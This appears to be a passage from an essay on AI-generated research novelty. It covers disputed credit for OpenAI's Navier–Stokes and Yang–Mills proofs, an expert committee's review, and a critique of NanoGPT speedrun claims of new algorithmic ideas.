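Terence Tao (2026) explains the basic strategy, which starts from an existing flow and repeatedly adds small, fast ripples. The slower parts of the flow amplify each set of ripples until it dominates, just in time for the next, finer set. The ripples hardly affect the slower parts, which keeps the process under control.

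Buckmaster and OpenAI dispute how OpenAI came to this method. Live Science's report *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) gives both sides. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work, and says Buckmaster's prompts to Codex in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Buckmaster also says OpenAI proposed that he write up the result as sole author, without Alpöge, who works at Anthropic.

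Buckmaster writes that the ideas behind the underlying strategy "are due to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa", in a passage quoted by the Mastodon commenter theHigherGeometer (2026). The commenter complains that OpenAI's paper failed to cite such recent work properly and asks why nobody had told the model to do a literature review.

If Buckmaster's history is right, OpenAI's proof is an adaptation in METR's sense, and a novelty track that required a new mechanism might have rejected it. Rejecting the solution to a Millennium Prize problem would be strange, but it would be consistent with a test of novelty rather than difficulty, even though making the strategy work for Navier–Stokes was extremely difficult.

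The case also shows that any reference set can miss unpublished work. A search of published papers could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, but not Buckmaster and Alpöge's extension. If OpenAI's denial is accurate, its agents found their own extension independently, but if private work did reach them, part of their apparent originality came from someone else. A Lean check can't show which happened. Torres quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz as saying that Lean "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". Only records of what the staff knew, what the agents read and what went into the model's training could settle it.

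Torres reports a similar complaint from Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun, two mathematicians in Dresden. They believe that their ChatGPT conversations about Gromov's soficity conjecture, a problem in group theory, contributed to a proof that OpenAI announced in August.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup with no outside force for the Navier–Stokes equations and, with Matei Coiculescu, for the Euler equations. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they used AI heavily for both. The strongest result in this line of work therefore came from people and models together, which makes it even harder to say how much of the novelty belongs to the AI.

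### The Yang–Mills committee

The check on OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof was more orderly. Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. On 26 October, OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

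A committee of five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they also say that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on. The committee agreed that OpenAI could claim a new theorem, but its finding about the earlier work makes it harder to credit the model with the whole method.

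A novelty track could use the same procedure. Experts in the field can name the earlier work a proof depends on, which is more useful than a single novelty score.

### A record and two new ideas in NanoGPT

Claims of novelty in machine learning can rest on much less than solving an open problem. *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, December 2025) described a benchmark built on the original NanoGPT speedrun and reported both a record time and the emergence of "novel algorithmic ideas".

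Their system used evolutionary search, in which a language model modified earlier programs, the benchmark ran the new versions, and the best ones became starting points for further changes. OpenAI's o3 produced about 900 programs this way. The fastest took 172.68 seconds, 1.4% less than the best human-written program, which took 175.2 seconds.

That program mainly changed how the weight matrices that Muon updates are stored, using a 16-bit number format (bf16) instead of a 32-bit one. The change is useful, but contestants had adjusted numerical precision before. The statistical evidence is also weak. Jin and colleagues give the winning program's loss as 3.280, right at the threshold, and report no repeat runs. One of the 900 programs could easily have passed by chance.

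They present two other programs as evidence of new ideas:

- GPT-5 proposed a form of attention in which all heads (parallel units that each look back over the text) share a few blocks of earlier text and divide the remaining blocks among themselves. This should cover the same text with less computation.
- Gemini 2.5 proposed a block that predicts how difficult each token is and sends harder tokens through larger parts of the network.

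Jin and colleagues show that both programs run, but not that either one trains a model faster. They also don't compare the ideas with earlier work. Gemini's idea closely resembles at least one earlier method, Google DeepMind's Mixture-of-Depths (2024), which trained models to spend more computation on some tokens than on others. The record is therefore a small gain from a familiar kind of change, and the two more ambitious ideas are untested. Jin and colleagues say that these ideas aren't groundbreaking.

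After 20 rounds, the system began prompting the model to sketch a creative idea before writing any code. Far fewer programs then worked, but the ones that did were better, and one set the record. Some of that improvement probably came from having better earlier programs to build on. A fair test would have used both kinds of prompt side by side from the start.

### Why proofs are an easier place to be original

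The same company's models can produce a new theory of matrices and fail to improve on Muon. The conditions are very different:

| | Open problem in mathematics | NanoGPT optimizer track |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A valid proof, which a computer can often check | An average loss below the threshold over several runs |
| Seed noise | None | A standard deviation of about 0.0013 per run |
| Partial progress | A proven step stays true, and other agents can use it | A gain can disappear when the rest of the recipe changes |
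| Rival | The best known result, which even a tiny improvement beats | A recipe that has had hundreds of tuning runs |
| Effort | 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes | 335 training runs by two agents in the novelty wave |

If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they spent about 100 agent-years on one problem. Exact checking makes this effort worthwhile, because an agent can try thousands of bad arguments and the checker will reject each one. In a speedrun, some of a thousand bad optimizers would look good by luck.

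The multiplication algorithm shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It would run far slower than ordinary multiplication software because it saves almost nothing and has an enormous overhead. An agent that kept only changes that reduced the running time would have discarded the idea at once. The idea survived because mathematicians accept a proof that the algorithm is faster for large enough numbers. The *n*√(log *n*) result came only seven weeks after the first tiny saving on the Fourier transform, and the November paper credits both OpenAI's earlier preprints and constructions by online contributors.

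The Fourier results and the Unique Games proof show that AI systems can do more than tune and recombine known methods, even if people supplied most of the ideas for Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills. OpenAI's list contains only successes, so it doesn't show how often a model finds a new method. The results also can't be compared directly with the speedrun, because Prime Intellect's novelty wave used models from the spring, while OpenAI's October results came from a model that, according to Harvey, the company had not yet released.

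They also leave open whether the same ability works when experiments are noisy. A direct test would be to run the newer model on the optimizer track, with many more agents and enough tuning for each idea. Asking it for proofs about optimizers would not be enough, because an optimizer with a poor worst case, such as NorMuon, can still train well.
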